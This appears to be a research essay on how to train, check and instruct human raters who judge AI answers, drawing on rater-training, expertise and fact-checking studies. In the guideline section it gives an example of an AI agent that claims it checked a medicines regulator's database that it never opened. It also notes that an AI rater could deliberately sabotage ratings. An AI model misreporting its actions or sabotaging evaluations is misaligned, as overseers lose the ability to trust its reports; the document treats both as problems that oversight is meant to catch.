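Suppose the ibuprofen answer claims that the drug can weaken a blood-pressure medicine, that a 2024 paper found this, and that a certain dose is safe. A rater who considers each claim separately can check the paper herself and ask a pharmacist about the dose. If she judges the answer as a whole, she might find that the paper is real and let that reassure her about the dose. Recchia and colleagues suspect their freelancers made this mistake.

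She also has to do each check properly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates the chance that a check passes a false claim from the chance that a person does the check wrongly. If a properly done check passes 5% of false claims, and people do it wrongly 20% of the time, up to 25% of false claims could get through. Training can reduce how often people do the check wrongly, but lowering the 5% requires a better check.

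Asking raters to judge before they see an AI's answer probably helps only if they do more than guess. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they had to decide before seeing it. But Recchia's freelancers also gave an estimate before doing any research, and this didn't protect them. A course could have raters look at the sources and write down a reason before they open the AI's verdict, then test whether this works better than a quick estimate.

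Confidence ratings are useful even without training. Among people who had read a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for the whole group. An employer could accept the confident judgments and send the rest to someone else. Raising the threshold to 85% raised accuracy by only one more percentage point, and 27.6% of the judgments met it.

Saying "I cannot tell" is the hardest of these habits to encourage, because many projects penalise it. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues paid their programmers $2 for saying they were unsure, $9 for being certain and right, and $1 for being certain and wrong. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked could expect $5 for claiming to be certain. The researchers discouraged "unsure" to get clear verdicts, but a course that teaches raters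 to admit ignorance won't achieve much if they then work under a payment scheme like that.

### Narrower questions, or AI raters

If nobody can judge a whole answer, people could judge only the parts they understand. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to do this for multiple-choice questions. A cardiologist might not know what is wrong with a patient, but can rule out heart disease. For each question, the researchers pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that option's field whether it is the answer. The specialist usually says no, and the researchers record whether the AI also avoided that option.

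With K options, they estimate the AI's accuracy from q, the share of ruled-out options that it avoided:

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

This works because a correct answer never matches a ruled-out option, and a wrong one matches it one time in K − 1. If there are four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Each judgment carries less information than a full answer would, so in this example the employer needs nearly four times as many to get an equally precise estimate. Specialists' mistakes also matter more. If they lowered the 90% to 89%, the estimate would fall by three points, to 67%.

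The method measures a model's average accuracy without needing anyone who can solve the problems. It can't determine whether a particular answer is right, and most answers raters see are not multiple-choice. But the principle applies to the ibuprofen answer, because a pharmacist can reject the dose without judging the tone or the reference.

The case for handing the work to AI raters is stronger now than when most of these experiments were done. Even then, Jain and colleagues found that their AI rater judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that read debates about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments, in which people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

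Carro and colleagues are more sceptical about AI judges, because debate helped those judges less reliably than it helped people. GPT-5.2 went from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both still finished well above the human judges' 57.6%, so an employer who wanted the right answers to these questions would have done better to ask the models. People gained more from debate here partly because they started with more to learn.

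People can still improve on AI judgments when they are given the right cases. Jain and colleagues used the AI rater's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and gave the other 280 sentences to people. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's sources, it rose to 91.3%, or about 70 more correct verdicts out of 1,918 than the AI rater alone. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, filtering preferences with AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human work improved it by 2.3. Stronger AI judges might narrow that gap.

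Jain and colleagues argue for keeping human raters even where they aren't more accurate than AI, because people have to say what they value, especially in situations nobody has faced before, and because a capable AI rater might deliberately sabotage the ratings. The risk of sabotage is a reason to have people check AI raters, but to do that well they need to practise on cases with known answers, and their employer needs to measure where they still outperform the AI. The 62% threshold suited one AI rater and one group of people, so a new model or a more experienced group would need a new threshold.

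## What has worked in training judges in other fields?

Psychologists have been testing ways to train managers to rate their staff since at least the 1970s. The job is much like rating a chatbot. A manager compares what she has seen with a standard and picks a number, and usually nobody can tell her whether the number is right. Researchers therefore script performances and film actors in them, so that they know roughly what score each performance deserves.

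### Warning raters about their biases

Early courses taught managers to avoid suspicious patterns in their scores. A manager who gives everyone high marks may be too lenient. One who gives an employee the same mark for everything may be letting a general impression decide every score, an error called halo. Trainers could spot these patterns without knowing how good the employees were, which made the courses easy to evaluate. But the patterns aren't always mistakes, because some people are good at everything.

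Training changed the patterns in raters' scores much more easily than it made the scores more accurate. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, had 123 students rate videos of actors doing two jobs. Error training reduced halo, more for one job than the other, but did not improve accuracy. Stamovlis (1990), in *The Effects of Frame-of-Reference and Rater Error Training*, describes the problem as a biased response set, in which raters learn a new way of distributing their scores instead of a better standard.

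*A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs* (Pulakos, 1983) compared error training with lessons in a shared standard. All 108 students rated videos of managers talking to a difficult subordinate. In the error session, the trainer introduced the first practice manager as very good, although he was good at some things and mediocre at others, with correct scores between 3.3 and 6.1 on a seven-point scale. The trainer then picked out students who had given the manager high marks throughout and explained the halo effect.

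A second group spent the same 90 minutes learning what good, average and poor performance looked like. A third had a shortened version of both lessons, and a fourth had no training. Everyone then rated six new managers on five aspects of the conversation.

| Training | Average distance from the correct score | Approximate correlation with the correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 points | 0.68 |
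| Error training | 1.22 points | 0.77 |
| Shared standard | 0.92 points | 0.84 |
| Both, in the same 90 minutes | 1.06 points | 0.77 |

Error training did not bring students significantly closer to the correct scores. It did help them tell better managers from worse ones, as the higher correlation shows, but adding it to the lesson on standards made that lesson less effective by the same measure. This may be because the combined session had less time for each part. Several students also said they deliberately spread out their ratings to avoid the errors, though they would have preferred to score a manager more evenly.

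The same thing could easily happen with AI raters. If a warning about favouring long answers made them mark down useful long answers too, the preference for length would disappear from the data, and their employer might conclude that the warning had worked.

### A session that teaches a shared standard

The more successful lesson is an early example of what psychologists now call frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a shared standard through defined dimensions, scored examples, practice and feedback. Pulakos's trainer began by explaining that any job has several parts and that a manager can be good at one and bad at another. The trainer then handed out the scales the students would use and explained each level. On the scale for developing the subordinate, for example, a manager who scored 7 took a strong interest in the subordinate's career and made good suggestions. A manager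 in the middle made general suggestions but seldom promised to help, and one at the bottom showed little or no interest.

Next the students watched a five-minute video and scored the manager. The trainer wrote everyone's scores on a flipchart, one aspect at a time, and asked students who disagreed which of the manager's actions they had in mind. The trainer had the correct scores but did not read them out. The group compared each action with the descriptions on the scale until the students could see what score it deserved. They repeated the exercise with a second, much weaker manager, then began the test.

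Pulakos had planned to teach seven scales in the 90-minute session, but students in pilot runs couldn't absorb them all, so she dropped two. Training improved accuracy on only three of the remaining five. She suspects those three described good and bad behaviour more concretely. The scale for building rapport, where training did not help, may have left more to the student's impression.

Preparing the answer key also took a lot of work. An earlier researcher had written eight scripts to match chosen levels of performance. Fourteen experts studied the scripts, watched the actors and scored them, and the average of their scores became the correct score. An AI company could similarly take a sound answer about ibuprofen and plant an invented reference in one copy and a wrong dose in another. This gives a more dependable key than asking experts to score whatever the model writes, because the designers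 know which faults are there. But a course like this teaches its experts' standard even if that standard is wrong.

### How much does it help?

Researchers often report the benefit of training as d, which compares the difference between two groups with the ordinary variation between people:

d = (average accuracy with training − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

*Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed the early experiments, and *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies. Frame-of-reference training improved accuracy by an average d of 0.83 in the first review and 0.50 in the second, according to *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019). If accuracy follows a bell curve,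 the average trained rater does better than about 80% of untrained raters at a d of 0.83, and better than about 69% at 0.50.

The later figure is safer to rely on because it rests on more evidence, but it averages different measures of accuracy, and Roch and colleagues found that training does not improve them all equally. Single experiments can also make training look more effective than it is. The averages in Pulakos's thesis imply a d of about 2 for the lesson on standards, but her students rated managers in the same scripted situation, using the same scales, right after the lesson.

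Some of the benefit may come from practice alone. *Rater training* describes an experiment that separated the parts of a frame-of-reference course and gave the comparison group a more demanding programme than earlier studies had. Repeated practice ratings made people more accurate, and feedback increased the effect. The lesson's content made raters agree more with one another but no more accurate than the comparison group. *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs* likewise found that feedback without a lecture improved some kinds of accuracy. An employer with only an hour for training would probably do well to spend most of it on scored practice.

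The training also has to fit the form that raters fill in. Pulakos (1984), in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, gave 144 students one of two forms. One asked how well a manager had done, and the other asked how many times he had done particular things. Lessons in what counts as good performance worked best for the first form, reducing the average error from 1.36 points to 0.89. They made almost no difference on the second, where the average error was 0.40 with the lessons and 0.41 without. Students who instead memorised the list of actions and practised keeping a mental tally halved that error, to 0.20.

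A rater who has learned to score helpfulness from 1 to 5 may therefore be no better than a beginner at counting how many claims in an answer lack a source. Pulakos's explanation is that people who set out to evaluate a performance remember whether it was good and then reconstruct the details to match that judgment.

### Knowing about biases is not the same as judging well

Rosales Sánchez and colleagues showed that a written test can be a misleading measure of training. They gave 85 psychology students one of several courses or no course, then tested them again a month later. Students who took error training raised their average score on a quiz about rating biases from 2.7 to 7.7 out of 10. But when they rated an office worker's performance on a nine-point scale, the gap between their ratings and the experts' went from 0.7 points to 0.8. For students who had learned about the dimensions of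 the job and a shared standard, the gap fell from 0.6 to 0.4, and to 0.2 a month later.

A fourth course combined error training with the other lessons and did about as well as the shared-standard course. So error training doesn't always do harm, at least when it doesn't take time from the other lessons. The researchers then tested the two successful courses on 42 employees, mostly managers or professionals. This time only the combined course was significantly better than no training.

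The courses took between two and thirteen hours, and people joined groups according to when they were free, so the groups may have differed to begin with. The students and employees also rated the same office worker three times, in two versions of a video that showed the same five working days in different orders. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people kept what they had learned for a month, but it doesn't show that they could apply it when rating someone new.

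### Weaker results with working professionals

Most rater-training experiments use students, who have little experience of the job they are judging. Doctors are a better comparison for the pharmacists and programmers who now rate AI answers, because both groups already have firm ideas about good work. *Rater Training in Medical Education* (Vergis, Leung and Roberston, 2020) covers 14 studies of training for doctors who assess trainees, ten of which showed no effect. None of the four studies on technical skills, such as tying surgical knots, showed a benefit.

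Many of these studies were too small to detect a moderate improvement. One tested eight surgeons, who already agreed closely without training. In the study that Vergis and colleagues consider the best in the group, hospital doctors took a four-day workshop on a standard form for observing trainees with patients. Their agreement improved and was still better eight months later. This is encouraging evidence that the effects of training can last, but four days is far more than most AI raters get, and the study measured agreement, which raters can reach without being accurate.

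Experienced people may also resist a standard that conflicts with their own. *Workplace-based assessment* suggests that training in medicine often disappoints because it explains the official form but doesn't address doctors' own ideas of good performance, so they learn to fill in the form but go on judging as before. A pharmacist who thinks any answer about drug interactions should end by referring the patient to a pharmacist will probably keep rewarding answers that do so until someone asks her to defend that view.

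Written standards alone may not be enough either. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, handlers of specialist search dogs received a list describing each level of performance, but at least some of them needed more. The paper suggests discussing the differences between levels and giving examples. *Teaching raters to see*, a 2026 paper on teaching in the health professions, similarly recommends comparing performances at adjacent levels. This seems sensible for AI work, since a rater who can tell a 1 from a 5 may still not know how a 3 differs from a 4.

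Frame-of-reference training should help an AI company's new raters apply its scales to answers like those in the course. There is less reason to expect a large effect on experts, and these experiments give almost no evidence about whether the training would help raters judge a new model. Pulakos's students rated new managers, but the same actor played the subordinate every time.

### When experience can be trusted

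Raters also learn by doing the job, and after a few months many will feel they can recognise a bad answer at a glance. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when such a feeling deserves trust. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition fails, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition worked, so they were surprised to agree on most of the answer. They concluded that intuition deserves trust only if the situation is regular enough for its signs to predict what will happen and the person has had the opportunity to learn those regularities. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler) adds that learning from experience requires immediate, accurate feedback.

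Fire commanders meet both conditions. Fires spread in regular ways, and a commander soon sees whether the roof collapses. Stock-pickers don't, because prices already reflect most of what a public sign could tell them, as Collins, in *Expertise*, explains. Rating AI answers is a mixture of tasks, some of which meet the conditions much better than others:

| Task | Do the same signs work on the next model? | Does the rater find out whether she was right? |
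|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a cited paper exists | Yes, if she searches for it | Usually within minutes |
| Decide whether a short program works | Yes, if she runs good tests | Partly, because tests can miss bugs |
| Spot false claims by their style | Often not | Only if someone checks the claims |
| Choose the answer a user would prefer | Partly, because users' needs change slowly | Rarely, because the user isn't there to ask |

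Experience is most likely to mislead raters in the third task. A model's style may be regular for several months, so a rater who gets quick feedback could learn it and be right to trust her impressions. When the model changes, she still feels just as sure. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain that he could tell who would succeed. The training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about each new candidate. Telling raters their average accuracy at the end of the month may have equally little effect on how confident they feel about the next answer.

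Expertise also takes time to build. Chess masters recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them, during which the rules of chess don't change. A rater may have a few months with a model before the next one replaces it, so she should probably practise on regularities that both will share, such as how medical evidence works or how a program fails.

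Skilled people often can't say what they have learned. Nurses in one neonatal unit could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests confirmed them, but at first couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them to go through particular cases in detail and discovered signs that weren't in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. Other nurses confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a course. This method suits AI work well. The expert readers who detected AI articles in the study by Russell and colleagues evidently knew more than their written guide contained, and asking them about particular articles might have brought out more of it. The interviewers would still need to test each sign against known answers, because experts can be wrong about which signs they use.

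Experts are also inconsistent. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality-test results to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, the researcher built a formula that imitated their judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician, because it weighed the same evidence the same way every time. A reward model likewise averages out many of its raters' careless choices but keeps the preferences they share, so training raters to avoid shared mistakes is more useful than training them to avoid occasional lapses.

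### Routine and adaptive experts

Kahneman and Klein's conditions explain how people become good at a stable task. The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki asked what happens when the task changes. *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986) distinguishes routine experts, who carry out a familiar procedure quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who understand why the procedure works and can alter it or invent another. For example, a cook who has made a dish perfectly a thousand times may still not know what to do when an ingredient runs out, unless they understand what it does in the dish and can find a substitute.

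One of Russell's expert readers relied on the words that ChatGPT overuses and did worse on articles by Claude. That looks like routine expertise. An adaptive rater would know that those words had been useful because ChatGPT used them more often than people did, and would check whether Claude did too before relying on them.

Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive if their tasks varied, if they could experiment without losing a reward, and if those around them valued understanding. Many rating projects offer varied tasks but not the other two conditions. A rater with five minutes per task and a quality score to protect has good reason to repeat whatever the last reviewer accepted. Hatano and Inagaki offer a theory of how expertise develops rather than a tested course, and they don't estimate how much changing working conditions would help. Their theory does suggest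 giving raters some practice that doesn't count towards their score.

### Short courses in reasoning

Another way to prepare for changing tasks is to teach reasoning that applies to many of them. The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies, in which volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested a course that took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, update their estimates when news arrived, and review their mistakes afterwards. It also included some advice on analysing politics.

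The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average of:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

In each of four years, trained forecasters scored between 6% and 11% better than untrained ones. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and misplaced confidence raises the score sharply. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. An improvement of the size seen in trained forecasters would lower an average score of 0.20 to about 0.18 or 0.19.

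The gain is small, but it is unusually good evidence of a lasting skill. Forecasters answered new questions every year about events that hadn't happened when the course was written, so remembering answers couldn't have helped them. Chang and colleagues leave to future research which parts of the course made the difference.

The course was also only part of why the winning team succeeded. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the team's victory to training, teamwork, the selection of the best forecasters into elite teams, and formulas for combining forecasts. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that the best forecasters had greater cognitive ability and political knowledge, were more open-minded, spent longer on their forecasts and updated them more often. An employer who copied only the one-hour course should expect a modest improvement.

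Unlike forecasters, who eventually learn what happened, most raters never find out whether an answer was right. To get similar feedback, they would need practice items with known answers and a score that rewards honest probabilities. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a training game that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned to give its staff this kind of practice. Players learn whether the things they are 80% sure of are true about 80% of the time. A rater could practise the same way on factual claims from old AI answers.

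Courses can also reduce particular biases. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) gave people either a half-hour video or a longer computer game about biases such as looking only for evidence that supports one's first idea. The game let people make these mistakes and then explained them. It reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two to three months later, while the video reduced it by about 19% both times. These are changes in scores on tests of the biases taught, and the experience of error training in staff appraisal is a reason not to treat them as gains in accuracy at a job.

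Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) came closer to testing a real decision. Students in three professional programmes played one of these games either before or after working on a business case. They didn't know the case was part of a study. They had to decide whether to enter a car in a race despite signs of engine trouble, a choice modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Students who had already trained were less likely to choose the option that fitted their first impression and ignored the warning signs. So people can apply such training without being reminded of it, at least soon afterwards.

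Even people who know the right method don't always use it. Kahneman and Klein recall a study in which experts in statistics, including two textbook authors, guessed badly at how many people an experiment needed, although they knew the rules for working it out. The researchers advised calculating the number instead. For AI raters too, requiring them to run the program or look up the dose may be more dependable than teaching them to resist a plausible answer.

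### Leaving the page to check it

Raters could use one habit of professional fact-checkers almost unchanged. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared pages about bullying from two organisations of children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body in the United States. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples, but its page looked just as professional.

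Historians and students mostly stayed on the pages, reading closely and considering the design, the references and the web address. The fact-checkers soon left, opened new tabs and searched for what others said about each organisation, a method Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, compared with half of the historians and a fifth of the students. The historians were highly skilled readers, but their skill didn't help much when the page was designed to persuade them.

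Many schools and libraries have instead taught students to judge a page with a checklist: whether it is up to date, names its author, cites sources and has a respectable web address. A careful propagandist can satisfy every item. Like a recent reference in an AI answer, these cues are quick to check and sometimes informative, but easy to supply. People who read laterally are harder to fool because their evidence comes from sources the page's author doesn't control.

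Wineburg and McGrew compared people who already had different jobs, so their study doesn't show that people can learn the habit, but later trials do. In McGrew and colleagues' 2019 study of 67 university students, those who had two 75-minute lessons improved more at evaluating online sources than those who didn't. Wineburg and colleagues (2022) then tested six 50-minute lessons, taught by ordinary teachers, in high schools across a city district. The 271 students in those classes improved significantly more than 228 comparable students in regular classes. The schools did not assign students to the lessons at random, but the result shows that students can learn the habit outside a laboratory.

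Of the methods from other fields, this is probably the easiest to apply to factual AI answers. The rater of the ibuprofen answer would stop rereading its explanation and look up what a medicines regulator says about the interaction. If she opened the cited paper, she would also check whether other researchers accept it. The lesson isn't about any particular model's habits, so a new model wouldn't make it obsolete.

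A rater who uses lateral reading still needs independent sources. Several websites may repeat one mistake, and some may have copied it from an AI system, so five pages that agree could amount to one piece of evidence. Asking a second chatbot has the same weakness if both chatbots were trained on the same pages. Lateral reading also doesn't help with text that nobody else has written about, such as a new program or a summary of a private document. In those cases, the rater has to compare the answer with the original material.

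### Why lessons rarely travel far

Psychologists call applying a lesson to a similar problem near transfer, and applying it to a very different problem or setting far transfer. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* (2002), Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argue that researchers had disagreed about far transfer partly because they meant different things by "far". They suggest asking how much the new situation differs from the original lesson in six respects: the subject, the place, the time since the lesson, the purpose, the social setting and the form of the task. They consider what people learned separately, since a fixed procedure may transfer differently from a general principle.

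To judge whether a rater's old training will still help, an employer needs to know both what it taught and how different the new work is. If she learned a list of the words the old model used most, the list becomes useless when she moves to a new chatbot, even if her desk, form and employer stay the same. Moving from chatbot answers to the records of an AI agent is a much bigger change, but a principle such as "compare the claim with the original record" could apply to both.

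Far transfer is rare partly because people don't notice that an old lesson applies. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed this in the early 1980s with a medical puzzle. A doctor must destroy a tumour with rays, but a ray strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Only about one student in ten thought of this unaided. Other students first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. About three in ten of these students solved the puzzle without a hint, and about three-quarters solved it once the researchers told them that the story might help. Most of them had understood the story well enough to use it, but many didn't notice that it applied until they got the hint.

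A rater might learn to check for invented citations but still accept an invented quotation from a user's own document, because it doesn't look like a citation. To connect the two, she needs to have learned that the fault in both cases is a claim about a source that nobody has checked against the source.

Comparing examples helps people see such connections. Gick and Holyoak found that students were more likely to solve the tumour puzzle after comparing two different stories with the same solution, and that a statement of the principle helped further. Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) found a similar effect with management students learning to negotiate. Students who compared two cases were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a later negotiation as those who considered the same two cases separately. The comparison required almost no extra resources.

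For AI raters, this suggests putting the invented citation next to the invented quotation and asking trainees what they have in common. The examples should come from several models and kinds of task, so trainees can't solve them all by recognising one model's style. They should also include sound answers that look suspicious, just as the image lesson for intelligence analysts included real photographs with flaws. The trainer can then explain the principle and give trainees a fresh case without telling them which lesson it tests. If trainees are told to check the quotation, the trainer can't tell whether they would have thought to do so themselves.

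Feedback on that fresh case should include the evidence. If raters see the original document and find that the quoted words aren't in it, they have practised a check that will also work on a paraphrase, a table or an agent's account of what a user approved.

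## How should guidelines be written to outlast a model version?

Even a well-trained rater will see answers her course didn't prepare her for, and then she has only the guidelines to go on. This happens more often with a new model, because it writes things the guidelines' writers had never seen. Guidelines can still help her if they make clear whose judgment she should apply and why each instruction is there.

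### What is the rater for?

Suppose a chatbot that used to only answer questions now offers to call the user's pharmacy about ibuprofen, and the guidelines don't mention phone calls. The rater could guess what the company would want, try to find out whether such calls help people, or say whether she would want one herself.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that would lead a rater to different answers. In the extension role, she applies the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to consider, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. In the evidence role, she helps the designers find something out, such as a fact about the world or what the public thinks. In the authority role, she belongs to a representative group that speaks for the public, and the designers have agreed to give the group's decisions some force even when they disagree.

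The table follows Coyne's account of how each role affects the work, except for the last column, which lists what is most likely to make the guidelines outdated.

| Role | What to ask | Whom to choose | What makes the guidelines out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who judge as the designers do | The company changes its policy |
| Evidence about a fact | Given what you know, is this true? | People who know the subject | The recommended check stops working |
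| Evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | A representative group, or people who know the community well | Little in the wording, though opinions change |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | A random, representative group | The system can do things the question doesn't cover |

Many guidelines leave the rater's role unclear. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to make sure answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne points out that a contractor could take this to mean harmless according to OpenAI, the public or herself, and suspects that such confusion partly explains why raters often disagree. This is a philosopher's argument, and Coyne calls for experiments on how much instructions change the way raters work. But it suggests an easy improvement, which is to add a sentence about the rater's role. That sentence would still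 help her when nothing else in the guidelines covers a case.

One answer may need raters in several roles. Coyne treats a medicine's dose as a matter of fact and the chatbot's tone as mostly the company's choice, and recommends collecting such judgments separately. Under guidelines for the ibuprofen answer, a pharmacist could therefore check the dose and someone who knows the company's style could judge the tone. If a new model writes in a different tone, the company can revise the instructions on tone without changing those on dose.

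### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view for every rater to apply, while under descriptive guidelines raters give their own views, so disagreement can be useful information. Extension needs prescriptive guidelines, and a survey of public opinion needs descriptive ones. Questions of fact fit neither type neatly, because the guidelines should prescribe how to check a dose but can't prescribe what the rater will find.

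To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues gave three groups of 20 people 200 Twitter posts that had divided earlier raters. One group said whether they personally found each post hateful. Another applied detailed criteria for hate speech. The third had only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
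| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

People with the short definition agreed no better than those who gave their own opinions, and tended to disagree about the same posts. An employer that wants raters to apply its policy therefore has to explain it at some length.

The explanation can become long. Röttger and colleagues note that Facebook's guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages in 2021, and that even then no guidelines can cover every case. A descriptive question such as "Do you find this hateful?" contains much less that can go out of date. It works on text from any model, although the employer may need to ask new people when opinions change.

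### What wording and examples do to people's answers

Guidelines usually include examples, and people copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked at 14 datasets of test questions that paid workers wrote for language models. On average, about 73% of the examples in the workers' instructions shared one obvious pattern of words, and so did about 61% of the questions they wrote. Workers on one dataset had to write questions about the length of events. All three examples they were given used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions in the test set.

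Some of that comes from the task, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about length. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write similar questions with or without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions when students had examples and 38% when they didn't. Only ten people took part, but a second task showed a similar difference, 32% with examples and 8% without.

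The pattern can then limit what a model learns. On one dataset about numbers, a model trained only on questions that fitted the pattern scored about 76 out of 100 on similar questions and 32 on the rest. The gap was smaller on the other datasets, but the result matters for raters who write questions and ideal answers for chatbots. People who judge answers may also look only for the kinds of fault shown in their examples, though this study didn't test that. Adding more examples of the same kind may not help. Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a varied pool of examples and showing each worker a different random selection.

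The rating form also affects raters' answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, gave 33 computer science students 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's early dataset. Two students judged each pair. They scored each answer separately from 1 to 5, and on another occasion chose the better answer and said how much better it was. Students agreed with each other about equally well in both formats, but when the same student judged the same pair both ways, the verdicts matched only 60% of the time.

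Only about a quarter of the pairs that strongly divided students in one format also did so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the format than on the answers. That may be too strong, because they didn't have students repeat the same format. With two people rating each pair, some of the strong disagreements would probably have shifted to other pairs anyway. Still, an employer who changes the rating form and the model at the same time won't know which change made raters disagree.

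People change their minds about identical items. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes one person who rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper also examines PluriHarms, a dataset in which people scored the harmfulness of requests to AI systems. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of people's paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

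Ghafouri and colleagues then divided the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and report that removing the inconsistent ones flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. An appendix compares each half with panels drawn from all raters and lists 17 flips for the consistent half and 11 for the inconsistent half, out of 150 requests. The 18.6% may be the sum of both, in which case removing the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11%.

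The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, either. The researchers called a rater inconsistent if her scores varied a lot within one theme, such as self-harm, compared with her scores in general. But a careful rater should score a worried parent's question about self-harm very differently from a request for methods. Removing such raters would make the labels stricter without making them more accurate, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

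A safer use of their work is to show raters a few items twice. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. If many raters contradict themselves on the same item, the guidelines are probably unclear about it. Before raters score an answer, it might also help to have them write down what it would enable someone to do, so that technical wording affects their scores less.

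### Rules, principles and worked examples

*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) describes a rule as an instruction to do a particular thing in particular circumstances, and a standard as a goal that people must work out how to reach. In rating work, "principle" is a clearer word for such a goal, because "standard" can also mean a level on a scale. Guidelines can give the reason for a principle, or teach by showing a case and its correct score.

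Suppose a company's guidelines contain a tip that suited last year's chatbot: "Distrust any paper from the past two years." The old chatbot couldn't search the web. It told a user that ibuprofen was safe with a blood-pressure drug and cited a recent paper that didn't exist. The new one is an agent that can use websites. It gives the same advice and says it checked a medicines regulator's database, but the record of its actions shows it never opened it.

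| Form | Instruction | Old answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tip | Distrust any paper from the past two years. | Raises suspicion | Doesn't apply, as there is no paper |
| Rule | Search for every cited paper. If one doesn't exist, give no more than 2 for correctness. | Catches the invention | Doesn't apply |
| Principle with a reason | Give credit for a source only after confirming that it supports the claim, because users rely on sources when they can't check the advice themselves. | Catches it if the rater looks for the paper | Applies, but the rater must think of opening the record |
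| Worked example | An answer says a 2023 trial found a sleeping pill safe in pregnancy. No such trial exists, so correctness is 2. | Catches it if the rater sees the similarity | May miss it, because a database check doesn't look like a trial |

The rule is the easiest to follow, and it improves on the original tip because it doesn't penalise a real paper for being recent. But a rater could follow it perfectly and still give the new answer full marks. The company could add a rule about databases, then others about phone calls and private files. According to *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), scoring rules grow more complex as the material becomes more varied, because the criteria interact and the rules have to cover every unusual case.

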